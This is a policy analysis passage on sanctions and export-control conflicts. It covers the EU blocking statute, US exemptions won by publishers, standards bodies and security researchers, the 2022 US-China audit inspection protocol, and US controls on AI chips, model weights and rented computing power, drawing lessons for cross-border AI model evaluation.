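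Such cases cover only a small part of the problem, because they need an existing contract and a customer willing to sue. The statute does not oblige companies to start doing business with Iran. When a company lets a contract expire or never bids for one, it is rarely possible to prove that it did so to comply with US sanctions. For the same reason, the lack of fines does not show how many companies broke the law, though the departures from Iran suggest that many did.

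### Why companies obeyed Washington

A company under contradictory orders will usually obey the state whose penalty has the higher expected cost, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by its likelihood. Suppose a German manufacturer earns €200 million a year in the United States and thinks that staying in Iran carries a 1 per cent chance of losing a year of that income. The expected cost of staying is €2 million. The largest German fine for leaving was €500,000, and no company had yet paid one. Leaving is cheaper even if the fine is certain, unless the company's Iranian business is worth more than the €1.5 million difference.

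A lawsuit can make leaving harder, since a court may revive the contract or award damages. But the proportionality test reduces that risk for companies with large American interests. Higher fines would help somewhat, though a fine large enough to outweigh losing the American market would ruin the companies the statute is meant to protect.

The balance had been different in 1982, when the pipeline contracts were large and the Americans could mainly withhold goods and technology. By 2018 the threat extended to banking and the dollar, and for most firms Iran was a small market. (The same reasoning need not favour Washington in every case. China, whose Commerce Ministry issued its first blocking order in May 2026, has a much bigger market to withhold than Iran had.)

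### The statute as a bargaining chip

Defenders of the statute can reply that its main purpose was to strengthen Europe's negotiating position, and that it may look idle because it succeeded in 1996 and 1997. European ministers were already discussing a blocking law when Clinton first suspended Title III in July 1996, and the understanding came less than five months after they adopted one. Lieberknecht notes that the EU stepped up its diplomacy while preparing the statute, and that the resulting compromise left the statute with "virtually no area of application".

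The statute may have given the EU some leverage in the Cuba dispute, but its effect is hard to separate from other pressures. The WTO case, pending at the same time, threatened the United States with a formal defeat. Clinton also had his own reasons to avoid a quarrel with allies, and he had not asked for Title III. In 2018 the EU already had the statute and extended it within weeks, but the United States refused its requests for broad exemptions. The statute's leverage seems to have depended on an American administration that already wanted a settlement.

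Reform might have made the threat more credible. The Commission consulted companies on changes in 2021, and Sidley expected stricter enforcement to follow. But when Schmidt wrote in January 2026, the statute had not been amended since 2018. She lists proposals for more uniform enforcement, faster authorisation decisions and better compensation for companies.

The EU now faces the same choice over the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which prosecutes individuals for war crimes and other grave offences. After the United States sanctioned four of its judges, Slovenia asked Brussels in June 2025 to use the statute, according to JURIST's *EU officials reaffirm support for ICC in response to US sanctions* (2025). On 9 October 2026 the United States added the court itself to its sanctions list, with temporary exemptions. The Coalition for the International Criminal Court's *Open Letter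 to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026) warned that banks, insurers and technology companies serving the court could face secondary sanctions, and urged the EU to activate the statute immediately. Members of the European Parliament from across the political spectrum made the same demand.

The Commission has not yet used the statute to protect the ICC from US sanctions. Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, called it a last resort in November, according to EconoTimes' *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating* (2026). On 4 December the justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, said there was still room for diplomacy and declined to say whether the EU would use the statute (Anadolu Ajansı's *AB'nin UCM'yi ABD yaptırımlarından koruyacak "Engelleme Tüzüğü"ne ilişkin belirsizlik sürüyor*). Keeping it in reserve makes sense as a bargaining tactic only if Washington believes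 that European companies would obey it. TRT World Research Centre's *A Shield with Gaps* casts doubt on whether they would, because the EU cannot make its companies put European law ahead of access to the American market.

One of the American exemptions expires on 7 April 2027, and Reboul (2026), in *The Clock Is Ticking*, urges the Commission to act before then. The Commission would have to add the new sanctions to the annex, and the Parliament and the member states would again have two months to object. Unless both agreed to waive that period, the Commission would need to decide by early February.

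## Exemptions won for scholarly publishing, technical standards and security research

European governments countered American rules with their own. Publishers, engineers and computer security researchers instead asked the authorities to exempt their work. They mostly succeeded, though some waited years.

### Editing papers from Iran

American sanctions law has contained an exemption for information since 1988, known as the Berman amendment after its sponsor, Representative Howard Berman of California. It denies the president any authority to regulate, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of publications, films, artworks and other informational materials. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the US Treasury agency that administers sanctions, interpreted the amendment narrowly. Its regulations exempted only works that already existed in full, not any "substantive or artistic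 alteration or enhancement", so an American publisher could import a finished Iranian book but could not help improve it.

In 2001 a bank refused to transfer money for an engineering conference in Tehran organised by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an American society with members around the world. IEEE then asked OFAC which of its other activities might also break the rules. While it waited for an answer, it stopped editing papers from Iran, Cuba, Libya and Sudan, although it still sent them out for peer review. According to Physics Today's *US Government Backs Off From Imposing Restrictions on Publishers* (2004), IEEE had published about 30 Iranian papers unedited over the previous year. Members in the four countries also lost their IEEE e-mail addresses, access to its online database and conference discounts. Most of the roughly 1,800 members in Iran gave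 up their membership.

On 30 September 2003, OFAC said that reordering sentences, correcting grammar or replacing "inappropriate words" in Iranian authors' manuscripts could amount to a prohibited service to Iran, for which IEEE needed a licence. The American Historical Association noted that publishers could still accept camera-ready copy, meaning pages already laid out for printing.

More than 5,000 IEEE members signed a petition against the society's restrictions. IEEE arranged a meeting between OFAC and scholarly publishers in February 2004. The following month, Rep. Berman, who wrote the amendment, called OFAC's position "patently absurd" and argued that editing is part of publication and therefore exempt (*Letter from Rep. Berman to Richard Newcomb, Director of OFAC*, 2004).

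In a letter of 2 April, OFAC (2004) conceded that peer review and copy-editing were exempt. It would still treat any collaboration "resulting in co-authorship or the equivalent thereof" as a prohibited export of services. For example, an American reviewer could point out flaws in an Iranian author's analysis but could not rewrite it with her.

That September, two publishers' associations, the writers' organisation PEN American Center and a small publishing house sued OFAC in New York. They argued that its regulations violated the constitutional protection of free speech, the Berman amendment and a later amendment that reinforced it. According to AUPresses' *Publishers and Authors File Suit Against Treasury Department*, the journal *Mathematical Geology* had already cancelled an Iranian paper on earthquake prediction, and the University of Alabama Press had suspended two books by Cuban scholars.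 The Iranian Nobel laureate Shirin Ebadi also sued, over her memoir.

Less than three months later, on 17 December 2004, OFAC issued general licences for publishing, which anyone who meets their terms can use without applying. OFAC's *Cuban Assets Control Regulations, Sudanese Sanctions Regulations, and Iranian Transactions Regulations* (2004) authorised all transactions "necessary and ordinarily incident" to publishing and marketing manuscripts, books, journals and newspapers. It specifically allowed Americans to pay advances, edit substantively and collaborate on creating a work, so it permitted the co-authorship that OFAC had ruled out in April.

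The licences did not apply if a sanctioned government took part, although universities and research institutions did not count as government. The licences also did not cover software development, or information that needed a licence under the Export Administration Regulations. An American seismologist could now write a paper on earthquake hazards with a colleague at a university in Tehran, but the two could not rely on the licences to write a forecasting program.

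OFAC revised the licences in August 2007 to remove doubts about electronic publishing, and the plaintiffs dropped their case (AUPresses, *Government Issues New Regulations on Publications from Cuba, Iran, and Sudan*, 2007). Six years had passed since the bank refused IEEE's transfer. The plaintiffs reserved the right to sue again, because they had never accepted that they needed a licence to publish. The distinction mattered in practice because OFAC can rewrite its own licences but cannot repeal the Berman amendment, which is an act of Congress.

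### Huawei's peer reviewers

On 16 May 2019 BIS put the telecoms company Huawei and 68 of its affiliates on the Entity List, its list of foreign parties who may not receive items subject to the EAR without a licence. IEEE issued a first statement on the listing on 22 May, and by the end of the month it had barred Huawei employees from reviewing and editing papers for its journals. IEEE warned of "severe legal implications" if those employees saw technical research, according to Pandaily's *IEEE Lifts Ban on Huawei Employees*.

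Chinese scientists protested. The China Computer Federation suspended cooperation with IEEE's publications division (siliconindia, *Science publisher IEEE lifts ban on Huawei reviewers*). On 2 June IEEE readmitted the reviewers because the Commerce Department had told it that the export controls did not apply to its publishing (South China Morning Post, *US-based engineering body IEEE reinstates Huawei employees to peer review process*, 2019). BIS did not need to change its rules, which already allowed IEEE to keep the reviewers.

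### Standards meetings with listed companies

Standards work was harder to exempt than IEEE's journals. Huawei sat on many of the international committees that write technical standards, the common specifications that let, for example, one maker's phone connect to another maker's network. Engineers on these committees exchange technical proposals long before anyone publishes the result, and they often do not know who employs the other participants.

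BIS's first measures on standards work were short-lived. In May 2019 it temporarily allowed companies to work with Huawei on 5G standards. In August it withdrew that permission, saying existing rules were enough, and posted an advisory opinion explaining them. It withdrew the opinion ten months later.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Release of "Technology" to Certain Entities on the Entity List* (2020) replaced the opinion on 18 June 2020. The rule allowed participants in a standards organisation to share technology with Huawei and its affiliates without a licence if the technology was on no specific control list, a category BIS labels EAR99, or was controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons. It used a government definition of a "voluntary consensus standards body" to define a standards organisation, so each committee had to work out whether it qualified.

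Among listed companies, the rule also covered only Huawei and its affiliates. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2020) told BIS that the Entity List had "particularly affected" its members because so many of them work in standards bodies. Most of the 22 relevant comments complained that companies still did not know what they could lawfully do when another listed firm took part in standards work.

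The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Authorization of Certain "Items" to Entities on the Entity List* (September 2022) based the permission on a defined activity instead of a defined organisation, provided that the participants intended to publish the resulting standard. It added low-level software and some cryptography, and extended the permission beyond Huawei. BIS also asked whether the scope was wide enough for American companies to lead in fields such as artificial intelligence.

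The permission still applied only to licence requirements that came from one section of the regulations. Since June 2020 BIS had listed more than 400 further entities under other sections, so a growing number of listed entities fell outside the permission. Commenters also objected that the definition left out mandatory standards, such as those for aircraft, and seemed to leave out work done after a standard is published, when companies test whether their products conform to it.

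In July 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) accepted most of these points. It removed qualifying releases from the scope of the EAR, no matter which restricted party under its end-user rules receives them. A standards-related activity now includes "the development, adoption, or application of a standard", and a standard is any document that sets rules or technical characteristics for products or production methods "for common and repeated use". A release qualifies only if the technology or software is low-level or belongs to the specified kinds of cryptography, and if the standard is already public or the participants intend to publish it.

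BIS issued the first usable standards exemption 13 months after it listed Huawei, and the broad one a little over five years after the listing. It justified each expansion on grounds of American self-interest. It argued that if American engineers stayed away from standards work, others would write the standards, which would harm national security far more than letting listed companies see some low-level technology.

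The 2024 wording could cover some AI safety work. Suppose American and Chinese engineers draft a public standard for reporting the results of model tests, and one of the Chinese engineers works for a listed company. They may share low-level technology to write the standard and later to apply it. The exemption would not cover more tightly controlled technology needed for the tests themselves.

### Code that proves a flaw

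Computer security researchers had a different problem, because the information they need to share can be dangerous. A researcher who finds a flaw in a router often proves it to the manufacturer by sending a short program that exploits the flaw, which an attacker could also use.

Governments in the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on common lists of weapons and dual-use technology to control, and each country then writes the lists into its own law. In December 2013 the members, then 41 countries, followed French and British proposals and expanded the lists to cover platforms for delivering and commanding "intrusion software", along with technology for developing it. The main targets were products such as FinFisher, a commercial spyware program. Just Security warned early on that the wording did not clearly separate such products from information about vulnerabilities or even from programs that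 update themselves.

In May 2015 the Commerce Department proposed to write the controls into US law. Researchers objected that the control on technology would cover automatic flaw-finding tools and demonstration programs like the one in the router example. Much of this work goes privately to a manufacturer or client, so an exemption for published research would not have covered it. Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* describes a "deluge" of opposing comments and a reprimand from a congressional oversight committee. The department withdrew its proposal, and in March 2016 the Commerce Secretary, Penny Pritzker, wrote that the United States would try to have the intrusion software controls removed.

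The American delegation brought technical experts into the talks, including Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure. In December 2017 the members kept the controls but exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response. These changes were important for people who repair software, although The Register's *Infosec controls relaxed a little after latest Wassenaar meeting* (2017) described them as a few minor changes in wording. CyberScoop, relying on Moussouris, reported that researchers doing either kind of work would no longer have to worry about needing a licence to share their tools abroad.

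The agreed definition of vulnerability disclosure covers identifying or reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analysing it with them, to resolve it. Incident response covers exchanging necessary information about an attack with the people responsible for dealing with it. A researcher in Boston can send her program to the router's manufacturer in another country, but cannot use the exemption to trade it with a collector of such programs.

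The exemption took four years to negotiate and about another four to enter American law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its rule in October 2021, effective March 2022. Its *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) use the same two terms as the Wassenaar text. The United States had not adopted the intrusion software controls until then either, which limited the second delay's effect on American researchers.

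### Restricting more than the law required

Even under OFAC's strictest interpretation in 2003, journals could publish Iranian papers that needed no editing. The American Chemical Society still stopped publishing any papers from embargoed countries, though authors there had sent it almost 200 submissions that year, according to PEN America's *Illegal Trafficking*. It resumed in February 2004, two days after OFAC met with the publishers. Its head of publications said the embargo had put the society "at odds with our own ethical guidelines" (quoted in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2013)).

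The American Institute of Physics and the American Association for the Advancement of Science read the same law as IEEE but refused to comply with OFAC's rules, as IEEE Spectrum's *U.S. Treasury Department Issues Free Press Ruling* (2004) acknowledged. OFAC's change of position suggests that the two organizations had judged the law better than IEEE. But they were taking a risk, since the 2004 plaintiffs put the possible penalties at ten years in prison or a $1 million fine for each violation.

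Such penalties give a society reason to be cautious even when enforcement is unlikely. The society and its officers may be punished if it wrongly publishes a paper, whereas the loss from wrongly refusing one falls mainly on the author and potential readers. Its lawyers therefore have little reason to recommend the bolder reading of the rules. Moving abroad would not have helped IEEE, because it was incorporated in New York and Americans would still have done some of the work.

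Standards bodies reacted similarly. One commenter told BIS that its legal department would probably forbid it to attend any meeting where a listed party might be present, although the rules restrict what people release, not whom they meet. Others said companies were constantly "over-screening", rechecking a committee's members against every government list. Some standards organisations came to see the United States as a poor place to hold meetings.

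A narrow exemption can add to doubts about what else is allowed. When the 2020 BIS exemption named only Huawei, companies could reasonably infer that they needed a licence to share the same technology with any other listed firm. OFAC's April 2004 letter to IEEE left similar doubts. An OFAC official said that the letter applied to other publishers in a similar position, but the publishers' association replied that it did not protect journals whose editing worked differently.

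Asking regulators for clarification risks an unfavourable answer. IEEE got a favourable one within days in 2019, but its earlier question led OFAC to declare ordinary copy-editing unlawful. Most publishers had been editing as usual without asking. That was easier at first, but it left the regulations in place, and OFAC rewrote them only after IEEE had pressed the issue and other publishers had sued.

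### How the exemptions are drafted

All three exemptions depend on the purpose of the exchange. A purpose is easy to claim but hard for officials to check, so each exemption also includes other tests.

| Exemption | Purpose | Publication | Kind of information | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing licences, 2004 | Publishing and marketing written works | The end product is a written publication | No software development, and nothing that needs an export licence | Not a sanctioned government; universities qualify |
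| Standards rule, 2024 | Developing, adopting or applying a standard | The standard is public or meant to be | Low-level technology and software, and some cryptography | Any party restricted under the EAR's end-user rules |
| Wassenaar exemption, 2017 | Fixing a flaw or responding to an attack | Not required | Technology connected with intrusion software | Those responsible for the fix or the response |

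The publication test in the standards rule requires the standard to be public, but not the information exchanged. One commenter gave BIS the example of a "plugfest", where competing manufacturers privately test unreleased products against each other to find out why they will not connect. If they are applying a published standard and share only low-level technology, they can keep the details secret and still use the exemption. Evaluators who want to keep their test questions private would need a similar allowance.

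The publishing licences would be a poor model for cooperation between governments. They exclude the sanctioned state and anyone acting for it, so a similar clause in an AI rule would exclude a government testing institute unless it counted as a research institution. The standards rule has no such exclusion. A Russian aviation agency and its American counterpart both take part in the United Nations body that sets civil aviation standards, and BIS cited this as a reason for covering all restricted parties.

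The Wassenaar exemption is the only one of the three that releases the sensitive information the control was written to restrict. Its drafters could accept this because the information goes only to people who can fix the problem. A report on how testers got past an AI model's safeguards raises much the same difficulty, since the developer needs the details but an attacker could use them too. The kind of exemption now under discussion for AI evaluation could name the developer as a permitted recipient. But a software flaw usually has an identifiable owner who can fix it, whereas a method that works on many companies' models may have to go to all of them, including those on the Entity List.

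## How the United States and China settled the inspection of Chinese audit files

For more than a decade, US law required auditors in Shanghai of companies listed in New York to open their audit files to US inspectors, while Chinese law forbade them to hand over the files without official permission. The two governments reached an agreement in August 2022, and American inspectors were still working under it in Shanghai in October 2026.

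### The duty to inspect and the duty to refuse

After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that inspects auditors under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator. A firm that audits a US-listed company must register with the PCAOB, wherever the firm is based. The PCAOB inspects the largest firms every year and most others at least once every three years. Congress deliberately included foreign auditors because leaving them out would have created "a significant loophole", according to the act's legislative history, which George Botic, then the PCAOB's acting chair, quoted in a 2025 speech (PCAOB, *Financial Statement Auditors*).

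Inspectors need the auditor's working papers because they cannot judge an audit from the published accounts. The papers record the auditor's checks and include bank confirmations, contracts, samples of sales and notes of talks with managers. The papers on a Chinese oil company may describe its reserves, and those on a ride-hailing company may contain passengers' details.

In 2009 the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) and China's secrecy and archives authorities issued rules that kept audit files in the country unless officials approved their transfer. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022) calls China an "outlier" because most countries had reached inspection agreements with US regulators. A revised Securities Law, in force since March 2020, also bars foreign regulators from gathering evidence in China on their own and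 bars anyone from sending documents about securities business out of the country without approval. China's data laws later added more approval requirements.

China maintained that inspections required a cooperative agreement, but did not reject them outright (PCAOB 2021). The rule against a state enforcing its law in another country supported China's position, but the United States was free to decide whose shares could trade in New York.

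### The case against the big firms' affiliates

The SEC first put pressure on the auditors. In May 2011 Deloitte's Chinese affiliate resigned as auditor of Longtop, a Chinese software company listed in New York, after finding signs of false bank records. When the SEC demanded its working papers, the affiliate refused, arguing that under Chinese law the firm could lose its licence and its partners could be prosecuted.

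In December 2012 the SEC brought a case before one of its own administrative judges against the Chinese affiliates of Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG, PwC and a smaller network, BDO. They had refused to hand over papers on nine Chinese companies that the SEC was investigating. In January 2014 the judge barred the four largest from auditing US-listed companies for six months. He gave little weight to their argument that Chinese law prevented them from complying, because they had registered in the United States and built the business knowing that they might have to refuse such a demand.

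The ban never took effect. The firms appealed, and in February 2015 the four settled for $500,000 each. By then the CSRC had itself begun passing audit papers to the SEC. A ban would also have hurt American multinationals, because the same firms audited their Chinese subsidiaries, and it would have punished auditors for a restriction that only Beijing could lift.

The settlement covered papers that the SEC needed to investigate particular companies, but routine inspections by the PCAOB remained blocked. PCAOB officials had held talks in Beijing in July 2011 with the stated aim of "a cooperative resolution", according to the Journal of Accountancy. In 2013 the two sides signed a memorandum on sharing documents for investigations, but neither the talks nor the memorandum gave inspectors access to the files.

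### The 2020 act and its deadline

In spring 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, disclosed that employees had invented about $300 million of sales. That December Congress enacted the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. The act requires the PCAOB to determine whether a foreign authority's position prevents it from "completely" inspecting auditors in that jurisdiction. If it does, the SEC must identify the listed companies that use those auditors. The SEC must ban trading in a company's shares once it has identified the company for three consecutive years.

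The penalty therefore fell on the companies rather than their auditors. Alibaba could lose its New York listing because Beijing would not let its auditor show the audit files to American inspectors. The word "completely" in the act also left the American negotiators little room to accept partial access.

The PCAOB made its first determination against mainland China and Hong Kong in December 2021, so the law firm Davis Polk calculated that the earliest bans would come in 2024. Mondaq's *PCAOB and China Sign Agreement on Audit Firm Inspections and Investigations* (2022) put the value of the threatened securities at about $1.5 trillion. Congress was meanwhile considering a bill to cut the three years to two, and it enacted that change in December 2022.

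In March 2022 the SEC began naming companies. Orrick (2022) dates China's softer stance from April. That month the CSRC proposed to delete a requirement from its 2009 rules that Chinese regulators lead any on-site inspection, and it began helping the PCAOB obtain documents for three new investigations of Chinese and Hong Kong auditors.

### What the protocol allows

On 26 August 2022 the PCAOB signed a Statement of Protocol with the CSRC and China's finance ministry. The parties did not publish the text. Hogan Lovells compared their summaries of it and found differences in emphasis.

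| Matter | American summary | Chinese summary |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of files | The PCAOB alone chooses the firms, audits and suspected violations, without consulting Chinese authorities | The two sides coordinate their plans in advance |
| Interviews | The PCAOB can question anyone who worked on an audit | Interviews take place with Chinese participation and assistance |
| Documents | Inspectors see complete working papers and retain what they need | US inspectors obtain papers through Chinese regulators, with special protection for certain data |

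These summaries conflict less than they seem to. In the first round, the PCAOB chose the files and told the Chinese authorities and the firms which ones only after the signing, so that they could make arrangements. It also gave the CSRC a list of witnesses, and the CSRC had them appear on the PCAOB's timetable. According to Miller Canfield's *U.S. and China Sign Statement of Protocol on China-Based Audit Firms Inspection*, Chinese officials could take part in interviews, but the Americans asked their questions directly and brought their own stenographers.

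The protocol has a view-only procedure for some restricted data, which lets inspectors read the material in full but not take a copy. For example, an inspector could read a customer list to check that the auditor had tested real sales, and leave with notes on the test but not the customers' names. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (26 August 2022) says the agreement also lets inspectors retain information "as needed".

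Neither state had to give up its law under these terms. The files left China through the CSRC, with the approval that Chinese law requires, and the PCAOB could still report complete access. Beijing could also present the deal as one between equals. *Chinese authorities sign agreement with U.S. on audit oversight* (2022), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, quoted a CSRC official as saying that either side could inspect firms in the other country. China's right to inspect American firms had little practical value, since hardly any American companies list shares in mainland China.

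Two weeks before the signing, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Their departure left fewer sensitive files open to later inspections and may have made it easier for Beijing to sign.

### Nine weeks in Hong Kong

More than 30 PCAOB staff inspected KPMG Huazhen, a mainland firm, and PwC's Hong Kong firm from September to November 2022. They worked in Hong Kong for about three weeks longer than usual, with more than double the usual team. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) of 15 December records that they first chose three audits at one firm and two at the other, then added one at each firm in which that firm had assisted another auditor. They chose an eighth after a firm disclosed new information on the first day. The selection included large state-owned companies and sensitive industries, which Chinese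 authorities had previously kept closed to inspectors.

To test the agreement, the PCAOB asked for two document transfers, one halfway through the fieldwork and one at the end, and the Chinese authorities met both deadlines. On 15 December 2022 the board voted to withdraw its 2021 determination. This reset the countdown to delisting for about 200 companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *China ADR-Delisting Threat Eases as US Gets Access to Audits* (2022).

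Outsiders have to take the finding of complete access largely on trust, because the PCAOB both negotiated the agreement and judged whether China was keeping it, and the agreement's text and the audit files are confidential. The PCAOB did choose files that China had previously refused to open, which made the test harder to pass.

The inspection reports, published in May 2023, found deficiencies in seven of the eight audits inspected, including all four at KPMG Huazhen and three of the four at PwC. The two firms held 40 per cent of the market for auditing US-listed companies from mainland China and Hong Kong, Prentice and Price reported for Reuters. A deficiency means that the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion, not that the company's accounts were false. Inspectors deliberately pick risky audits, so the deficiency rate for all Chinese audits may be lower. PCAOB chair Erica Williams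 had said in December 2022 that the preliminary findings resembled those of other first inspections around the world (PCAOB (2022)).

### The agreement under review

A second round in 2023 covered about a dozen Chinese companies, including Didi and Tencent Music, according to the Taipei Times (2023). That November the PCAOB fined three Chinese and Hong Kong firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million. It was the first time the PCAOB had punished a mainland firm for deficient audits, as Williams pointed out in *Chair Williams Statement on the PCAOB’s Enforcement Orders Against China-Based Firms*, but the firm, Shandong Haoxin, was small. PwC's mainland and Hong Kong firms paid $7 million of the total because their staff had shared answers to internal training tests, which had little to do with access to working papers.

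Inspections have continued every year. In September 2025 Botic reported critical findings at every firm inspected in China and Hong Kong. He also said that about 70 companies based in mainland China had listed in the United States so far that year, most of them with auditors outside China. The PCAOB's power to inspect Chinese firms is less useful if newly listed companies hire auditors elsewhere, and Botic promised close scrutiny.

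Some US politicians think the protocol gives China too much. In July 2025 Representative John Moolenaar and Senator Rick Scott (2025) wrote to the SEC that the protocol lets the Chinese government control access to auditors and "withhold certain categories of information". Their letter does not identify a file that the PCAOB failed to see. Their complaint has some basis, though, because inspectors cannot keep documents they see under the view-only procedure, which makes those documents harder to use as evidence later.

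That year the House voted to abolish the PCAOB, the agreement's American signatory, and move its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped the provision. Enforcement slowed anyway. Worldwide, the PCAOB completed 28 actions over audits in 2025 before Williams left in July and only five afterwards, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*.

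The SEC appointed a new PCAOB board in January 2026. In February, SEC chairman Paul Atkins told senators that the new members would examine whether there was "robust access by competent auditors" to Chinese companies, amid suspicions that China was gaming the deal (Roland (2026), in *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*). The new board's first published enforcement order, in July, was against Zhen Hui, a small Hong Kong firm. The board revoked the firm's registration and fined the firm and its managing partner $60,000 over six audits (Ho (2026), in *PCAOB issues first enforcement order since January*).

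In October Demetrios Logothetis, the PCAOB's new chairman, became the first head of the organisation to visit mainland China, where he spent four days. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reported that he watched an inspection in Shanghai and met the CSRC's chairman in Beijing. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) described the visit as an effort to sustain the 2022 agreement.

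### What a model evaluation would lack

Williams said that access "was only possible because of the leverage Congress created". She had an interest in praising Congress, but the timing supports her claim. Talks had gone on for more than a decade without a full inspection, and the protocol came 20 months after the act. The SEC's case against the auditors had also posed a serious threat but produced much less. The act probably did better because it put listings that China valued at risk, on a timetable that no American official could extend without finding that access was complete.

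No comparable benefit depends on a joint evaluation of an AI model. No Chinese developer would lose access to American investors by refusing foreign testers, and American developers that do not sell in China have no Chinese market to lose. Either government could make testing a condition of selling models in its market, as the United States made audit inspection a condition of trading shares, but that would put little pressure on a developer that releases its weights for anyone to download. Neither country has set a deadline after which refusal brings a penalty, so a government that dislikes the terms can wait.

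The view-only procedure is easier to copy. Testers can send prompts to a model while the weights stay on the developer's computers, much as the PCAOB's inspectors read files they could not take away. But an inspector can leave most of an audit file's secrets out of her report, because they are specific details such as names or oil reserves. In a safety test, the finding itself may be secret, such as a way to make a model explain how to produce a pathogen, and the tester will remember it after the test ends.

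Permission to test AI models would also be harder to arrange. Only China restricted the movement of audit papers, so the CSRC's consent was enough to release them. For AI models, both countries have export controls, so testers might need approval from each. The PCAOB also knew what a complete inspection involved, because it already inspected auditors in more than 50 jurisdictions. Model evaluators have no comparable established procedure, so the two governments would first have to agree on what counts as complete access to a model.

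## US controls on AI chips, models and computing power

US law controls AI chips much more strictly than the models trained on them. As of December 2026, an American company needs a licence to ship an Nvidia H200 chip to a university in Beijing. It probably doesn't need one to send that university a model's unpublished weights, unless the university is on a restricted list or plans a forbidden use. Computing power rented over the internet was largely outside export control until the November 2026 rule.

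### Which chips need a licence

BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the trillions of operations a chip can perform per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The main control category covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and some lower-rated chips that are powerful for their size. Related software and technology, such as chip designs, need licences too.

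For years the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed applications to send these chips to China under a "presumption of denial", meaning it would normally refuse. President Trump announced an exception for the H200 on 8 December 2025, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the exception into effect on 15 January. BIS now decides case by case on chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, if they were already on sale in the United States.

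The conditions require an independent American laboratory to test samples from each shipment in the United States, where the chips presumably incur a 25 per cent tariff on arrival. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to American customers. The exporter must also certify that its exports will not disrupt American orders, and must list any remote users who are based, or whose parent companies are based, in China or six other countries.

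The January change covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. If a Chinese company wants the same H200s for its subsidiary in Malaysia, the presumption of denial still applies. Oddly, a Chinese company now has a better chance of getting the chips at home than abroad, and BIS cannot easily supervise either site.

Some companies doubted that they needed a licence for such subsidiaries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had introduced the requirement in November 2023, but in January 2025 it moved the provision into a larger rule that it later said it would not enforce. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the requirement was still in force. It applies everywhere outside the United States to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in Country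 Group D:5, the BIS list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. Genuine data centre operators could keep using the chips they already had "until further notice". Quartz (2026) reported that the issue was whether Chinese AI companies had been able to get advanced chips through their operations in countries such as Malaysia.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also tries to stop Chinese companies from having foreign factories make restricted chips to their designs. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out extra checks for chip factories and packaging firms. The factories and firms must presume that an advanced logic chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise, and the November 2026 rule left them fewer ways to do so.

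### The AI Diffusion Rule and the control on weights

The larger rule was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The Biden administration published it on 15 January, in its last week. The rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for some countries. It also created the first US export control specifically for model weights, under the classification 4E091.

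That control covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations whose developers had not published the weights, according to the law firm King & Spalding. Ten thousand H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed would take almost ten months to reach that figure. A new foreign direct product rule extended the control to weights produced abroad on chips made with US technology. A Toronto lab that had trained its own model on Nvidia chips could therefore have needed American permission to send it to a partner.

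Companies had 120 days from publication to comply with most of the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). On 13 May 2025, two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the regulations until BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists 4E091 among the provisions removed.

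Under *Part 734*, unpublished weights of American origin are still subject to the EAR even though the classification was removed, while weights that anyone can download are not. Because unpublished weights no longer have their own control category, they most likely count as EAR99, and an American company can send EAR99 items to most Chinese recipients without a licence.

Although no published rule names model weights, a company still needs a licence to share them if the recipient is on the Entity List, or if the company knows that the model is meant for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons or for certain military-intelligence users. Weights bundled with other software may also need a licence because of that software. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence for a particular product, as it did in April 2025 for Nvidia's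 H20 chip. A developer planning to share weights with a Chinese institute would therefore be wise to ask BIS for a ruling first.

(The larger obstacle is probably commercial. A closed model's weights are among its developer's most valuable secrets, and few developers would send a full copy to any outside tester.)

### Computing power rented abroad

BIS advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR (the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). It reasoned that a customer who runs a program on someone else's server, without downloading software or receiving controlled technology, has not received an export. A Chinese company that could not buy H100s could therefore rent them in Malaysia.

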